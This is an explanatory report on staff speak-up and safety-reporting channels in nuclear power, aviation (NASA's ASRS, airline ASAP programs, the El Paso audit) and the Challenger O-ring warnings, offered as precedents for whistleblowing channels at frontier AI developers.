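# Employee concerns programs in nuclear power, aviation and aerospace as precedents for AI labs

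## What speak-up channels are and how warnings fail

A speak-up channel is any route set up for staff to report a safety problem outside the ordinary chain of command. It can be a telephone hotline, an office that investigates complaints, a form that goes to a government agency or a procedure for objecting in writing to a manager's decision. Nuclear plants, airlines, aircraft makers and the US space agency have built such channels since the 1970s, often after an accident that someone had foreseen. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence have started to build them too. They can draw on the older industries' long record, which includes channels that staff trusted and used as well as channels that formally existed while warnings failed.

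Three US government agencies appear throughout that record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants, inspects them and penalises their operators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and can punish airlines and individuals who break its rules. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) runs the civil space program and is not a regulator, but it also collects safety reports from pilots and others on the FAA's behalf. The FAA gave NASA this job because it expected its own enforcement powers to discourage people from reporting, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

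Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and the safeguards it will put in place if it finds them. Microsoft's framework, for example, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A noncompliance report is a staff member's report that the developer is breaking its own framework, for example by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised. Older laws may not protect staff who make such reports. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues observed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that many whistleblower protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, and that a company that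 ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking the law.

### Who sees the hazard first, and what it costs to say so

Technicians see problems directly, such as a valve that sticks, while directors rely on summaries compiled from other summaries. The preamble to the EU's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), starts from the observation that people inside an organisation are "often the first to know" about a threat to the public. It adds that staff of firms that make or distribute products have much closer access to information about unsafe ones.

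Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, identified who had brought large corporate frauds to light. Employees accounted for 19% of cases, industry regulators for 16% and the media for 14%. Fraud differs from a safety problem such as a cracked pipe, and someone other than an employee exposed about four frauds in five. Still, employees exposed slightly more frauds than regulators did, without the regulators' inspectors and legal powers.

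The person who knows about a problem is typically experienced and well placed, though still junior to whoever makes the decision. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable cases. At least 90% were insiders. Roughly 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives, and their median age was 44.

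Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the higher figure includes cases with no clear record either way). Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of 43–57%, and four people received death threats. Beri and Baker warn that their sample leans towards famous cases, and severe retaliation may help make a case famous. But a much broader survey also found a high rate. In the 2023 edition of a worldwide poll by the compliance body ECI, which Jaeger summarised on the legal site JD Supra, 46% of people who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, the same share as in 2020. This figure may also be too high, because respondents decided for themselves what counted as retaliation.

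The incentives discourage speaking up even where an employer behaves decently. The person who raises a concern soon suffers for it personally, while the benefit is an avoided accident that nobody can point to.

### Five kinds of channel

Discussions of "whistleblowing" tend to lump together five arrangements that do different jobs.

| Arrangement | What a person brings to it | Who responds | Example |
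|---|---|---|---|
| Company concerns office | A worry that the person would rather not take to a manager | An office inside the company, separate from line management | A welder tells a nuclear plant's concerns office that a foreman skips inspections |
| Incident reporting | An event or near miss, often the reporter's own mistake | Analysts who look for patterns | A pilot tells NASA about misreading a chart and descending too early |
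| Formal dissent | A technical objection to a decision | The decision-maker, then a higher authority | An engineer objects in writing to a launch date and appeals the answer |
| Complaint to a regulator | A claim that the company is breaking safety rules | An agency that can inspect and penalise | A control-room operator calls the NRC about falsified test records |
| Whistleblower law | A claim that the employer punished someone for speaking up | A labour agency or a court | A dismissed engineer asks the US Department of Labor for the job back |

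The nuclear industry calls its concerns office an employee concerns program. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) describes such a program as an alternative to both line management and the corrective action program, the ordinary system in which a plant logs its problems and tracks the repairs. Many of the concerns the office receives are awkward to put in a log that colleagues can read, so it has to be able to keep names confidential. The guidance also recommends that the office be easy to reach, but not so prominent that everyone can see who walks in.

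Incident reporting differs from whistleblowing in that the reporter is often admitting their own mistake. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK* dates to 15 April 1976, is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, so a pilot who has made a mistake has little reason to hide it. The EU directive distinguishes protection for people who report their own honest mistakes, known as "just culture", from whistleblower protection. The difference matters when a company offers its incident statistics as proof of openness, because staff may report hundreds of their own mistakes and still not dare to accuse a manager.

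In a case of formal dissent, two competent people read the same data and disagree about what to do, even though nobody may have broken a rule or made a mistake. The NRC calls this a "differing professional opinion". Anonymity is useful in a concerns office, but it makes formal dissent harder because the person making a technical argument has to be available to answer questions about it.

Complaints to a regulator and claims under whistleblower law are the two channels most easily confused, because one dismissal at a nuclear plant can lead to both. The NRC calls a complaint an allegation, meaning a claim that has not yet been established. It can investigate and penalise the plant, including for retaliation, but it can't obtain a remedy for the dismissed worker, who has to seek one through the Department of Labor. The NRC defines retaliation as an adverse action taken at least partly because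 someone engaged in "protected activity", such as reporting a possible violation, refusing to do something unlawful or testifying. The labour case depends on the employer's motive, so an engineer can win it even if the safety problem they reported remains unfixed.

In practice, people move from internal channels to external ones. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied reported first to someone inside their own organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. People have long disagreed about how strongly to encourage internal reporting. When the NRC drafted its 1996 policy on raising concerns, commenters objected that it would discourage workers from coming to the agency. The NRC deleted a sentence about employees' duty to inform their employer, but kept the expectation that they would normally do so before contacting the agency, or at the same time.

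### Four ways a warning fails

A hazard that someone has noticed can still cause an accident, and the warning can fail at several points. The person who noticed the hazard may not report it, or the report may never reach anyone with the authority to act. People with that authority may hear the warning and overrule it, or the employer may punish the person who gave it.

Half of employees who witness misconduct do not report it, according to *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), a report by the compliance firm Ethisphere that draws on 1.2 million employee responses. Fear of dismissal is only part of the reason. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed employees about what they kept to themselves, and the most common reason was fear of being labeled negatively and damaging valued relationships. NYU Stern's page on Milliken and Morrison's research on employee silence puts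 the number of interviewees at 40 and lists the belief that speaking up would change nothing as the third most common reason. Morrison and two other colleagues later ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys and found that a sense of powerlessness played a key role, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*.

A formal channel can even discourage people from speaking up. *Making soft intelligence hard*, an interview study at three hospital sites, found that staff shared some worries only in confidence, because a formal report would set off a process they could not control. They would have to produce evidence that met official criteria, and they would share responsibility for whatever happened to the colleague they named.

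Warnings can stop partway even when nobody means to suppress them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way that division of labour and layers of reporting keep information from people who could act on it. Its example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which began when a relief valve stuck open. Operators there had grown used to handling small anomalies with informal workarounds, without reporting or analysing them, because they could not treat every oddity as a crisis. Together, the plant's staff knew a good deal, but the information did not reach anyone with the authority and knowledge to use it. In other cases, staff hide bad news more deliberately. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from earlier disasters, they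 do so mainly when the news threatens output or when no fix is available.

Overruled warnings are harder to judge. The engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 were heard and overruled. Barkett and colleagues think schedule pressure leads to such outcomes by shifting the burden of proof, so that managers stop asking for evidence that the system is safe and instead ask the objector for evidence that it is not. That is persuasive, but every organization has to overrule some objections, and the NRC concedes that not every concern is significant or even valid. People also remember the overruled warnings that preceded disasters and forget those that preceded nothing. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the process works but not how often it ends badly. A fair test of a dissent procedure is therefore whether the objection got a reasoned answer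 from someone with the authority to stop the work, even if the objector lost.

Punishing an employee for raising a concern discourages colleagues from raising their own, even if the plant fixed the fault that the employee reported. The NRC calls this a chilling effect and considers the mere belief that retaliation took place enough to cause it.

Writers often use "suppressed" for all of this. *Unsafe at any AUC* says business pressure led Boeing to "suppress" safety activities. Here the word describes work the company did not do properly, whether or not anyone warned it. *The trickle-down of political and economic control*, a study of government environmental scientists, uses the term for anything from open censorship to indirect influence by people who may never deal with the scientist. The sociologist Ron Westrum used the word more narrowly. In his scheme, according to the consultancy Excella,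 suppression means harming or stopping the person who brings bad news, and "encapsulation" means isolating that person so that nobody hears the news.

This loose usage matters in practice because the failures need different repairs. Barkett and colleagues write that in all three of their disasters (Challenger, Three Mile Island and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX) people raised concerns through proper channels and lost through proper processes, but their own account of Three Mile Island includes no example of this. They propose a written objection that managers must answer in writing and that is escalated outside the chain of command that is under pressure. This suits the Challenger engineers well, but it would have done little for operators who no longer thought their workarounds were worth reporting. Similarly, a hotline that hides callers' names may encourage a frightened technician to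 speak up, but it doesn't help an engineer whose managers have already listened and said no.

### What makes a channel credible

In its 1996 policy the NRC asked plants to make their alternative routes for raising concerns "accessible, credible, and effective". Access is easy to inspect. Credibility is mostly a matter of what staff believe, and the NRC itself named visible management support and employees' perceptions as the prime factors in whether a program succeeds. Four questions turn it into something that evidence can settle, at least in part:

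1. Do people use the channel?
2. Are the people who report safe?
3. Do their reports change decisions?
4. Can outsiders check?

The number of reports gives some evidence of whether people use a channel. ASRS has received more than 2 million since 1976, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, and people who were afraid to report would not have filed that many. A low number is ambiguous, because a plant with few concerns may be well run or its staff may be afraid to speak up. The NRC's 2005 guidance suggests comparing the concerns that staff raise internally with the allegations that reach the regulator. If allegations rise while internal concerns fall, staff have probably given up on the internal channel. Asking people what they would do gives much weaker evidence. Gallup found in 2020 that nine in ten employees said they would report unethical behaviour, but in a later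 analysis it found that only four in ten of those who knew of such behaviour had reported it.

On safety, the same guidance suggests tracking the share of reports that are anonymous, and comparing the retaliation complaints staff make to the NRC with those they make internally. A lukewarm appraisal, a transfer to a duller job or the loss of site access also counts as an adverse action, but is much harder than a dismissal for an outsider to spot or for the employee to prove.

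Whether reports change decisions is the hardest of the four to measure and may matter most to staff. At least 40% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers worried that no one would act, about as many as feared retaliation. The NRC suggests tracking the backlog of open concerns and their age, but this measures speed, and an office can close every file on time without changing anything. A specific decision that changed because of a report is better evidence, but organisations seldom publish such cases.

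The other three answers need outside checking because the company that runs a channel also holds its files. The NRC recommends surveys by organisations independent of the groups they survey, and it publishes some statistics on the allegations it receives, without details that could identify anyone. But in 2005 it told plants that it expected a healthy environment for raising concerns and did not require one by regulation. It also said its inspectors would not use the new guidance to grade plants, so a plant could ignore the guidance. The NRC's independent information came largely from plant staff who took their concerns directly to the regulator.

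## Protected reporting in aviation, from 1976 to today

### The warning that stayed inside United Airlines

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia about 25 miles short of Dulles International Airport, killing all 92 people aboard. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 727-231*, the controller cleared the aircraft for its approach 44 miles out without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet. During the descent he noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but the crew discussed this and concluded that the clearance removed the restriction. They expected the controller to warn them about high ground, but the controller expected them to avoid it on their own.

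Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. A NASA paper titled *ASRS* recounts that the pilots discovered their error only after landing. They reported it to a new internal program at United, and United warned all its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The airlines did lack a means of sharing information, as NASA usually tells the story, but NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) mentions that the FAA heard about the United incident too. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, also listed the FAA's inaction as a contributing factor, because the agency had known for several years that pilots and controllers misread each other's terminology and had not resolved the problem. A national reporting system could have passed United's warning to TWA,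 but it could not have made the FAA fix something the agency already knew about. The system that came out of the crash still cannot compel the FAA to act on known problems.

The FAA first tried to run such a system itself. In May 1975 it opened the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, promised not to use reports against the people who sent them, and offered a waiver of discipline that did not cover crimes, accidents, recklessness or gross negligence. Pilots and others distrusted the program anyway. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, a lawyer who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, blamed the FAA's power to punish the people who reported. He thought fear of punishment had held back incident reporting schemes since the 1940s. The FAA may well have meant its promise, but pilots had no way to check that its inspectors never saw their reports.

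So the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports, analyse them and remove the names. The FAA would pay for most of the work and grant the immunity. ASRS opened on these terms in April 1976. Connell of ASRS told AOPA it mattered that the legal text named NASA as the recipient, rather than just a third party outside the FAA. Pilots knew which organisation would hold their names, and the FAA could not quietly give the job to another.

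### What happens to a report sent to NASA

NASA's newsletter issue *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) includes a report from a private pilot who was flying up the California coast. The pilot couldn't reach controllers by radio, descended to stay below Monterey's controlled airspace, then turned to stay close to land and strayed into the core of that airspace for about a minute. No controller called about it. The pilot blamed a loss of awareness and a poor decision to fly under the airspace when flying over it was possible. The pilot also said that radio reception south of Carmel had been bad for years and suggested where to put a new transmitter. Reports often combine an admission of error with advice in this way. Reynard found that people admitted human error in more than 70% of reports.

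NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how ASRS handles a report. The report arrives through a website or by post, with the reporter's name on it. Two analysts, hired for their experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days and decide how urgently to treat it. Analysts also combine reports of the same event into one record and choose which reports to analyse in full. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something, which would be impossible if the report were anonymous, so ASRS collects the name at the start and removes it later.

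Once the analyst has finished, ASRS removes everything that could identify the person, the company or the aircraft. It date-stamps the top of the form, called the identification strip, and returns it to the reporter, then destroys the original. The strip is the reporter's proof of filing, and NASA keeps no copy of the details on it. By 1996, after 20 years and more than 338,000 reports, NASA could say that it had never broken a reporter's confidence. The two exceptions to this secrecy are reports of crimes, which ASRS passes to the Department of Justice, and reports of accidents, which it passes to the NTSB. In both cases it leaves the names attached and tells the reporter.

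Reynard separated two kinds of protection that people tend to run together. "Use immunity" means that the FAA may not use the report as evidence. A federal regulation has guaranteed this since 1979. "Transactional immunity" means that the FAA waives the penalty for the event itself, even if it learned of the event in some other way, for instance from a controller's radar. The reporter gets that second protection only on four conditions:

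1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification or competency.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they sent the report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

Even when the waiver applies, the FAA may record a finding that the pilot broke a rule. It waives only the fine or the suspension of the pilot's certificate. AOPA, which represents private pilots, has printed advice about the waiver under the title "Get-Out-of-Jail-Free Card", which overstates the protection.

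The original 1976 waiver was more generous, but the FAA narrowed it in July 1979 after a controversy. Reynard believed this saved the program, because a regulator under pressure to enforce its rules would eventually have abolished the broader waiver and the reporting system with it. He also thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without waiving penalties, but not without use immunity. This second point is more useful to anyone copying the design, because an organisation that can't promise to waive penalties can still promise never to use a report as evidence of the mistake.

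NASA then puts selected reports in a public database, prints some in its newsletter and sends alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them. In 2023, for example, it pointed out that a chart for pilots and a chart for controllers gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits. This was close to the kind of confusion that killed the people on Flight 514, but it was caught before it led to an accident. The FAA office responsible replied with a date for the correction.

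### How much the numbers prove

Billings, one of the NASA researchers who founded the system, counted 1,464 reports in its first quarter. The system received 2,568 reports in March 1996 and averaged 8,841 a month in 2023. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, put the 2025 average at 11,000 a month, and NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026.

Some of this growth comes from airlines' own reporting programs, which forward their reports to ASRS electronically, so a pilot who reports only to the airline can add to both counts. Reporting also varies widely by job. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 5,792 of the June 2026 reports, while mechanics sent 289, or about 2% of the total. In 1996, NASA was already trying to get more mechanics to take part. Mechanics may have fewer incidents to describe, but their small share is a reason for caution in treating the total as a sign that aviation staff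 in general feel free to report.

The totals also do not measure how often things go wrong. The *ASRS* paper warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events, although people sometimes treat them as one. NASA states on *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports.

Billings also recorded what happened to the warnings, which is better evidence of whether the system works. In that first quarter ASRS sent out 130 alert bulletins, nearly nine for every hundred reports. The FAA and others answered 108 of them, and in 70 of those cases somebody was taking action. In June 2026 ASRS issued 35 alerts, about 0.3 for every hundred reports it received that month. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that ASRS has become less vigilant. Several crew members may report the same event, and a pilot's momentary slip seldom calls for urgent action by anyone else. But the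 number of reports doesn't measure how many problems were fixed. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) also credits ASRS with a part in larger changes, such as the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, though nobody can say how much of a rule is due to one source of data.

### The programs at the airlines

ASRS can warn an airline about a confusing checklist, but it cannot rewrite the checklist or retrain the pilot who misread it. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) sends reports to people who can do these things. The FAA published the first guidance for ASAP on 8 January 1997 in an advisory circular, which explains an agency's policy without having the force of law. By January 2009, 73 airlines had joined, with a total of 172 agreements. More of these agreements covered pilots than any other group.

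The current version is the FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). A program begins with a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement signed by the company, the FAA and usually a union. Each signatory appoints one member of an event review committee (ERC), which reads the reports. The committee decides by consensus, which the circular defines as agreement on an answer that each member can accept "in the best interest of safety", even if they disagree about which answer is best. The circular also tells the three organisations not to overrule their own representatives, since a member who needs approval for every decision can't negotiate. If the committee can't agree about a report that involves an apparent violation or a medical or qualification issue, the FAA's member decides alone whether to accept it.

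The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts. The committee has to reject reports of intentional or reckless violations, and of events outside the person's work for the company. It also has to reject reports that appear to involve crime, alcohol, controlled substances, other substance abuse or deliberate falsification, which the FAA calls the "Big Five". It may reject a report of a repeated mistake that it has already dealt with for the same person. If the committee rejects a report in a Big Five case, the FAA and the company may use the whole report against the employee. If it rejects a report for any other reason, the FAA learns only the basic facts, such as the date, the flight and the apparent violation, and has to investigate without the employee's account.

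The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 presumes that a voluntary safety report qualifies, so the committee now needs a reason to exclude one. The 2020 circular also relaxed the deadline. Programs had pressed staff to report within 24 hours, and AIN (2017) quoted an FAA director who thought this worked well for flight operations. A pilot usually knows at once that they flew at the wrong altitude, but a mechanic may discover a mistake weeks later. The committee can now accept a late report if that serves safety, and lateness does not count against a report that is the only source of information about an event.

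ASAP has also become less optional. A 2015 regulation requires airlines to have a safety management system, including a confidential way for employees to report, and an ASAP satisfies that requirement. The FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to Support Corporate Safety Management* (2026) allows a corporation to cover all its employees with a single agreement, signed by one named executive. Previously, a company typically needed a separate agreement for each group of staff.

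### One report from filing to closure

Suppose a mechanic is changing an engine oil filter on a night shift. Before she can do the last step, running the engine to check for leaks, a colleague calls her away to another aircraft. When she comes back, she signs the job card, believing she has finished. At home the next morning, she realises she never did the leak check.

She files a report on the airline's ASAP website. The program's manager logs it, has someone check the engine and sends the report to the three committee members, removing her name if the airline uses that option. The FAA member could skip a meeting about routine hazards but must take part in this one, because a missed maintenance step is an apparent violation.

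The committee first has to decide what kind of mistake she made. She was at work and sober, and she had not done this before, but she certified work she had not done. The FAA defines falsification as a knowingly false statement and expressly excludes inadvertent omissions. If the committee believes she forgot the check, it accepts the report. If she knew the check was missing when she signed, her report falls under the Big Five, and both the FAA and the airline can use it against her.

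The members believe her and interview her about the night. They learn that the leak check is on the back of the card and the signature box is on the front. They propose two remedies. The first is for her to review the procedure for interrupted tasks with an instructor, which the airline keeps out of her training record and personnel file. If she refuses, the committee throws out the report and the FAA can investigate her. The second is a recommendation that the airline move the signature box to the back of the card, after the leak check. The head of maintenance may adopt, change or reject it. If he rejects it, the ASAP manager records his reason.

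If another mechanic had countersigned the card without looking, the committee could invite him to file his own report on the same terms. If he declined, it would refer his possible violation to the FAA.

After the mechanic has seen the instructor, the committee writes to her and closes the report. The airline may publish a version for other mechanics with the names removed. Once a year the committee reviews its records to see whether its remedies worked and whether a later change, such as a new edition of the job card, has undone them.

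The airline may not use her report to discipline her, but it may use information it obtained independently. If an inspector had found oil under the engine before she filed, the airline could have disciplined her on that evidence. The same might apply if she had acted responsibly and phoned her supervisor before filing. Pilots and airlines have clashed over this rule.

### A death in El Paso and the 2009 audit

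Early research on ASAP looked mostly at how committees work. In May 2000, Sandia Laboratories published a study of how members reached consensus on accepting reports and on corrective action. At that time, according to the American Institutes for Research's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, ASAP existed only as a trial with the pilots of one airline. The institute's own study took 12 months and produced 36 recommendations. One is that the ASAP manager should not vote, which leaves the manager free to step in when members quarrel. But the FAA office that runs ASAP paid for this study and selected committees it considered high-performing for the visits. Research of this kind can describe a good committee but can't show how common good committees are or whether ASAP prevents accidents.

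*FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), a much more critical examination by the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General, began with a complaint about a fatal accident. On 16 January 2006, an accident in El Paso, Texas, killed a contract mechanic who was looking for an oil leak while two airline pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours the pilots asked for the accident to go through their airline's ASAP, and the committee agreed. An FAA inspector thought that the pilots had intentionally disregarded safety, and complained to the Office of Inspector General, which audits the DOT, the FAA's parent department.

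The auditors found that the FAA's guidance did not bar the committee from accepting a report about a fatal accident. The FAA's member of the committee, a former pilot for the same airline, first saw the report when the committee met, seven days after the accident. The airline's and the union's members had received it immediately. The pilots received letters of warning for careless operation, and the FAA's investigation recommended a civil penalty of $55,000 against the airline. The committee turned down a similar request from the other mechanics involved.

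The DOT Office of Inspector General argued that accepting accidents into ASAP defeated the program's purpose, which is to bring out events that nobody would otherwise hear about. The NTSB investigates accidents anyway. The FAA replied that employees trusted ASAP and might be more candid there than in an interview with federal investigators, and that a committee could recommend repairs long before an official investigation ended. The auditors rejected the first point, saying that aviation professionals would understand their duty to be candid with a federal investigator. That answer is weak, because ASAP would have no reason to exist if the authorities could rely on professionals to be candid. The auditors had a stronger argument about speed, since NTSB teams usually arrive within hours and publish preliminary findings.

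The auditors also asked what the airlines did with the reports. One airline received 310 reports in a single quarter and listed three safety improvements. At another, pilots' missed checklist items topped the list of serious events in early 2006 and remained a problem in the next two quarterly reports. FAA inspectors forwarded such recurring problems to headquarters without investigating them, and headquarters did not analyse the reports for national trends. The auditors could not determine how often committees accepted reports of accidents, because the airlines held the records and confidentiality rules kept even government auditors out. The public cannot search the airlines' databases as it can NASA's.

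The FAA agreed with seven of the eight recommendations and partly with the other. It declined to exclude accidents, and the list of exclusions in the 2020 circular still doesn't mention them. It replaced the phrase "intentional disregard for safety", which had confused committee members for years, with separate definitions of reckless and intentional conduct.

Protected reports remain hard to interpret, as figures from charter operators show. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counted 2,079 reports about 1,458 events, down from the previous year. The foundation took this as an encouraging sign that its members were fixing problems, but said it would watch for "reporting fatigue". Earlier in the year, it had told AIN that a drop might mean only that fewer employees were taking part. The foundation's *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) concludes that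 the data can direct attention to where risks are concentrated but cannot yet measure how much risk has changed.

### Whether ASAP is an amnesty

The El Paso inspector asked whether a case involving a death should be closed with only minor administrative action. Others shared this concern. In the FAA's yearly reviews of ASAP, 50% of respondents in 2005 said people saw the program as an amnesty. The figure was 16% in 2006 and 25% in 2007. These percentages are less reliable than they look. For example, the 2006 review had 12 participants, so 16% was about two people.

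The FAA defends ASAP by saying that it corrects people instead of punishing them, and that it yields information the agency would mostly not get otherwise. The FAA also keeps the deciding vote on violations. Pilots' unions, by contrast, thought ASAP was not enough of an amnesty. The Air Line Pilots Association told the auditors that many pilots regarded the corrective action itself as punishment, particularly extra simulator training and check rides, in which an examiner tests a pilot's flying.

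This disagreement shut down several programs. Delta's pilots left theirs in December 2006 because the airline was ordering check rides for pilots who had filed reports. Delta's managers said that the union wanted a "hands-off" policy, under which the airline would not even interview a pilot who had reported. The program resumed in January 2009, after the FAA urged the pilots to return. American Airlines and its pilots' union could not agree on wording to limit discipline when the airline had learned of an event independently of any report, and the pilots' program lapsed. Pilots at US Airways and Comair also left. By the time the audit appeared in May 2009, US Airways had restored its agreement and American was restoring its own. The circular still allows any party to withdraw at any time and for any reason. This gives unions leverage over how an airline treats people who report, but staff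 can also lose the channel because of a dispute in which most of them had no part.

Whether the charge of amnesty is fair depends mainly on what the FAA would have known without the report. When a mechanic reports a mistake that nobody else noticed, the FAA learns about it and loses nothing by waiving the penalty, because it could not have imposed one without the report. In El Paso, the FAA already knew about the accident, so the committee's decision ruled out a penalty that the FAA might have imposed, and the public gained, at best, a franker account.

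In 2009 the FAA agreed to make clear, as the auditors wanted, that employees who file reports could still face administrative action, such as the warning letters in El Paso. Since October 2015, however, it has taken no administrative action over accepted reports. Pilots in the same position today would not get a letter if the committee accepted their report, but they would have to complete any training the committee required.

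### When the complaint is about a decision

Suppose the mechanic with the oil filter has made no mistake but thinks the airline has cut the time for engine checks too far. Her managers have heard her out and disagree. She can file an ASAP report, and the committee may well support her. But its recommendation goes to the department that made the decision, which can decline it. The program manager records the reason for any refusal and should tell senior management and the FAA about any systemic problem. The mechanic has no right of appeal, and the committee cannot ground an aircraft while the dispute continues.

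The immunity doesn't help her much either, because it protects people from penalties for breaking aviation rules and she has broken none. The airline can't use the report to discipline her, but neither ASAP nor ASRS has a remedy for the dull assignments and poor appraisals that may follow an argument with her boss.

She is even worse off if she skips the leak check on her supervisor's orders, knowing that the rules require it, because her violation is then intentional and the committee has to exclude her report. ASAP therefore works well for a mechanic who forgets a check but badly for one who obeys an improper order, although the FAA could learn far more about how the airline is run from the second case.

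NASA removes the reporter's name and destroys the original report, so nobody can later contact the reporter to discuss the evidence. Its August 2026 newsletter includes a report from an air traffic controller about an approach to Teterboro airport in New Jersey, where jets descend through airspace that small aircraft may cross without talking to anyone. The controller was "absolutely begging" for someone to review it and wrote that colleagues had been "screaming about this for years". NASA had not verified the account, and the FAA may have reasons for leaving the airspace as it is. If it does, the confidential database gives the controller no way to hear those reasons or respond to them.

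The founders of ASRS at NASA accepted this limit deliberately. The *ASRS* paper quotes Billings, who held that the industry and the regulator should be the ones to use the knowledge, because every safety improvement raises questions of cost and feasibility. The reporting system, he wrote, "must remain objective and dispassionate if it is to be credible". Airlines, unions and the FAA can all trust NASA partly because it never takes sides on what they should do next. If ASRS campaigned for controllers against the FAA, it would be more useful to the controller at Teterboro, but it would probably lose some of the trust that brings in the other 12,000 reports a month.

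The inspector in the El Paso case disagreed with an ASAP committee's decision, so ASAP was no use to him, and he took his objection to a confidential government hotline. A copy of his statement reached the FAA's member of the committee, a former pilot for the airline, who gave it to the airline and the pilots' union because he felt they were entitled to see it.

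## Challenger in 1986 and the reporting system NASA built afterwards

By January 1986 NASA had collected confidential reports from pilots for almost ten years, but it had no similar system for the people who worked on its own spacecraft. On 28 January the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, already knew that gas was damaging the seals in these joints. The evening before the launch they had advised NASA to wait for warmer weather.

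President Reagan appointed a commission led by former Secretary of State William Rogers to investigate the accident. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in June 1986, includes enough memos and testimony for a reader to follow the warnings year by year and, just before the launch, hour by hour.

### Warnings about the joint, 1977 to 1985

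Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two thin rubber loops called O-rings in each joint between segments kept the burning gas inside. The primary ring was supposed to seal the joint, and the secondary ring was a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch either ring.

In a 1977 test, pressure bent the joint open, though its designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos, in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed and sent up the management chain. The Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

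On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Marshall did not mention this at the top-level readiness review before the next flight. In December 1982, Marshall accepted Ray's view that the backup ring might not seal, and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA headquarters then waived the rule that required a backup. Managers at Marshall still believed the backup ring would work in all but the worst cases.

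NASA accepted more damage to the rings as the damage got worse. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called this way of deciding "a kind of Russian roulette". In 1984 Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA kept flying on that margin. In April 1985 gas eroded 0.171 inches of a primary ring in a nozzle joint, at the bottom of the booster, and damaged the backup too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, blamed a leak test at too low a pressure, which could have missed a badly seated ring. He imposed a "launch constraint", which required NASA to resolve or explain the problem before flying again, and then waived it for six flights in a row.

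Cold came up as a possible cause in January 1985, after a launch at which the O-rings were at 53°F, the lowest temperature so far. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, found the grease between two rings blackened "just like coal", which meant that gas had got past the primary ring. Mulloy asked for a full history of the problem, and an 18-page briefing at Marshall named low temperature as a factor. By the top-level review on 21 February, the briefing had shrunk to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

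On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering. He warned that if what had happened to the nozzle joint happened to a joint between segments, it was a "jump ball" whether that joint would hold, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a team dedicated to the problem. Lund announced one three weeks later, but it had only eight to ten engineers and little help from the rest of the company. In October Robert Ebeling, one of Thiokol's managers, began a report with the word "HELP!" He thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. When the Commission asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

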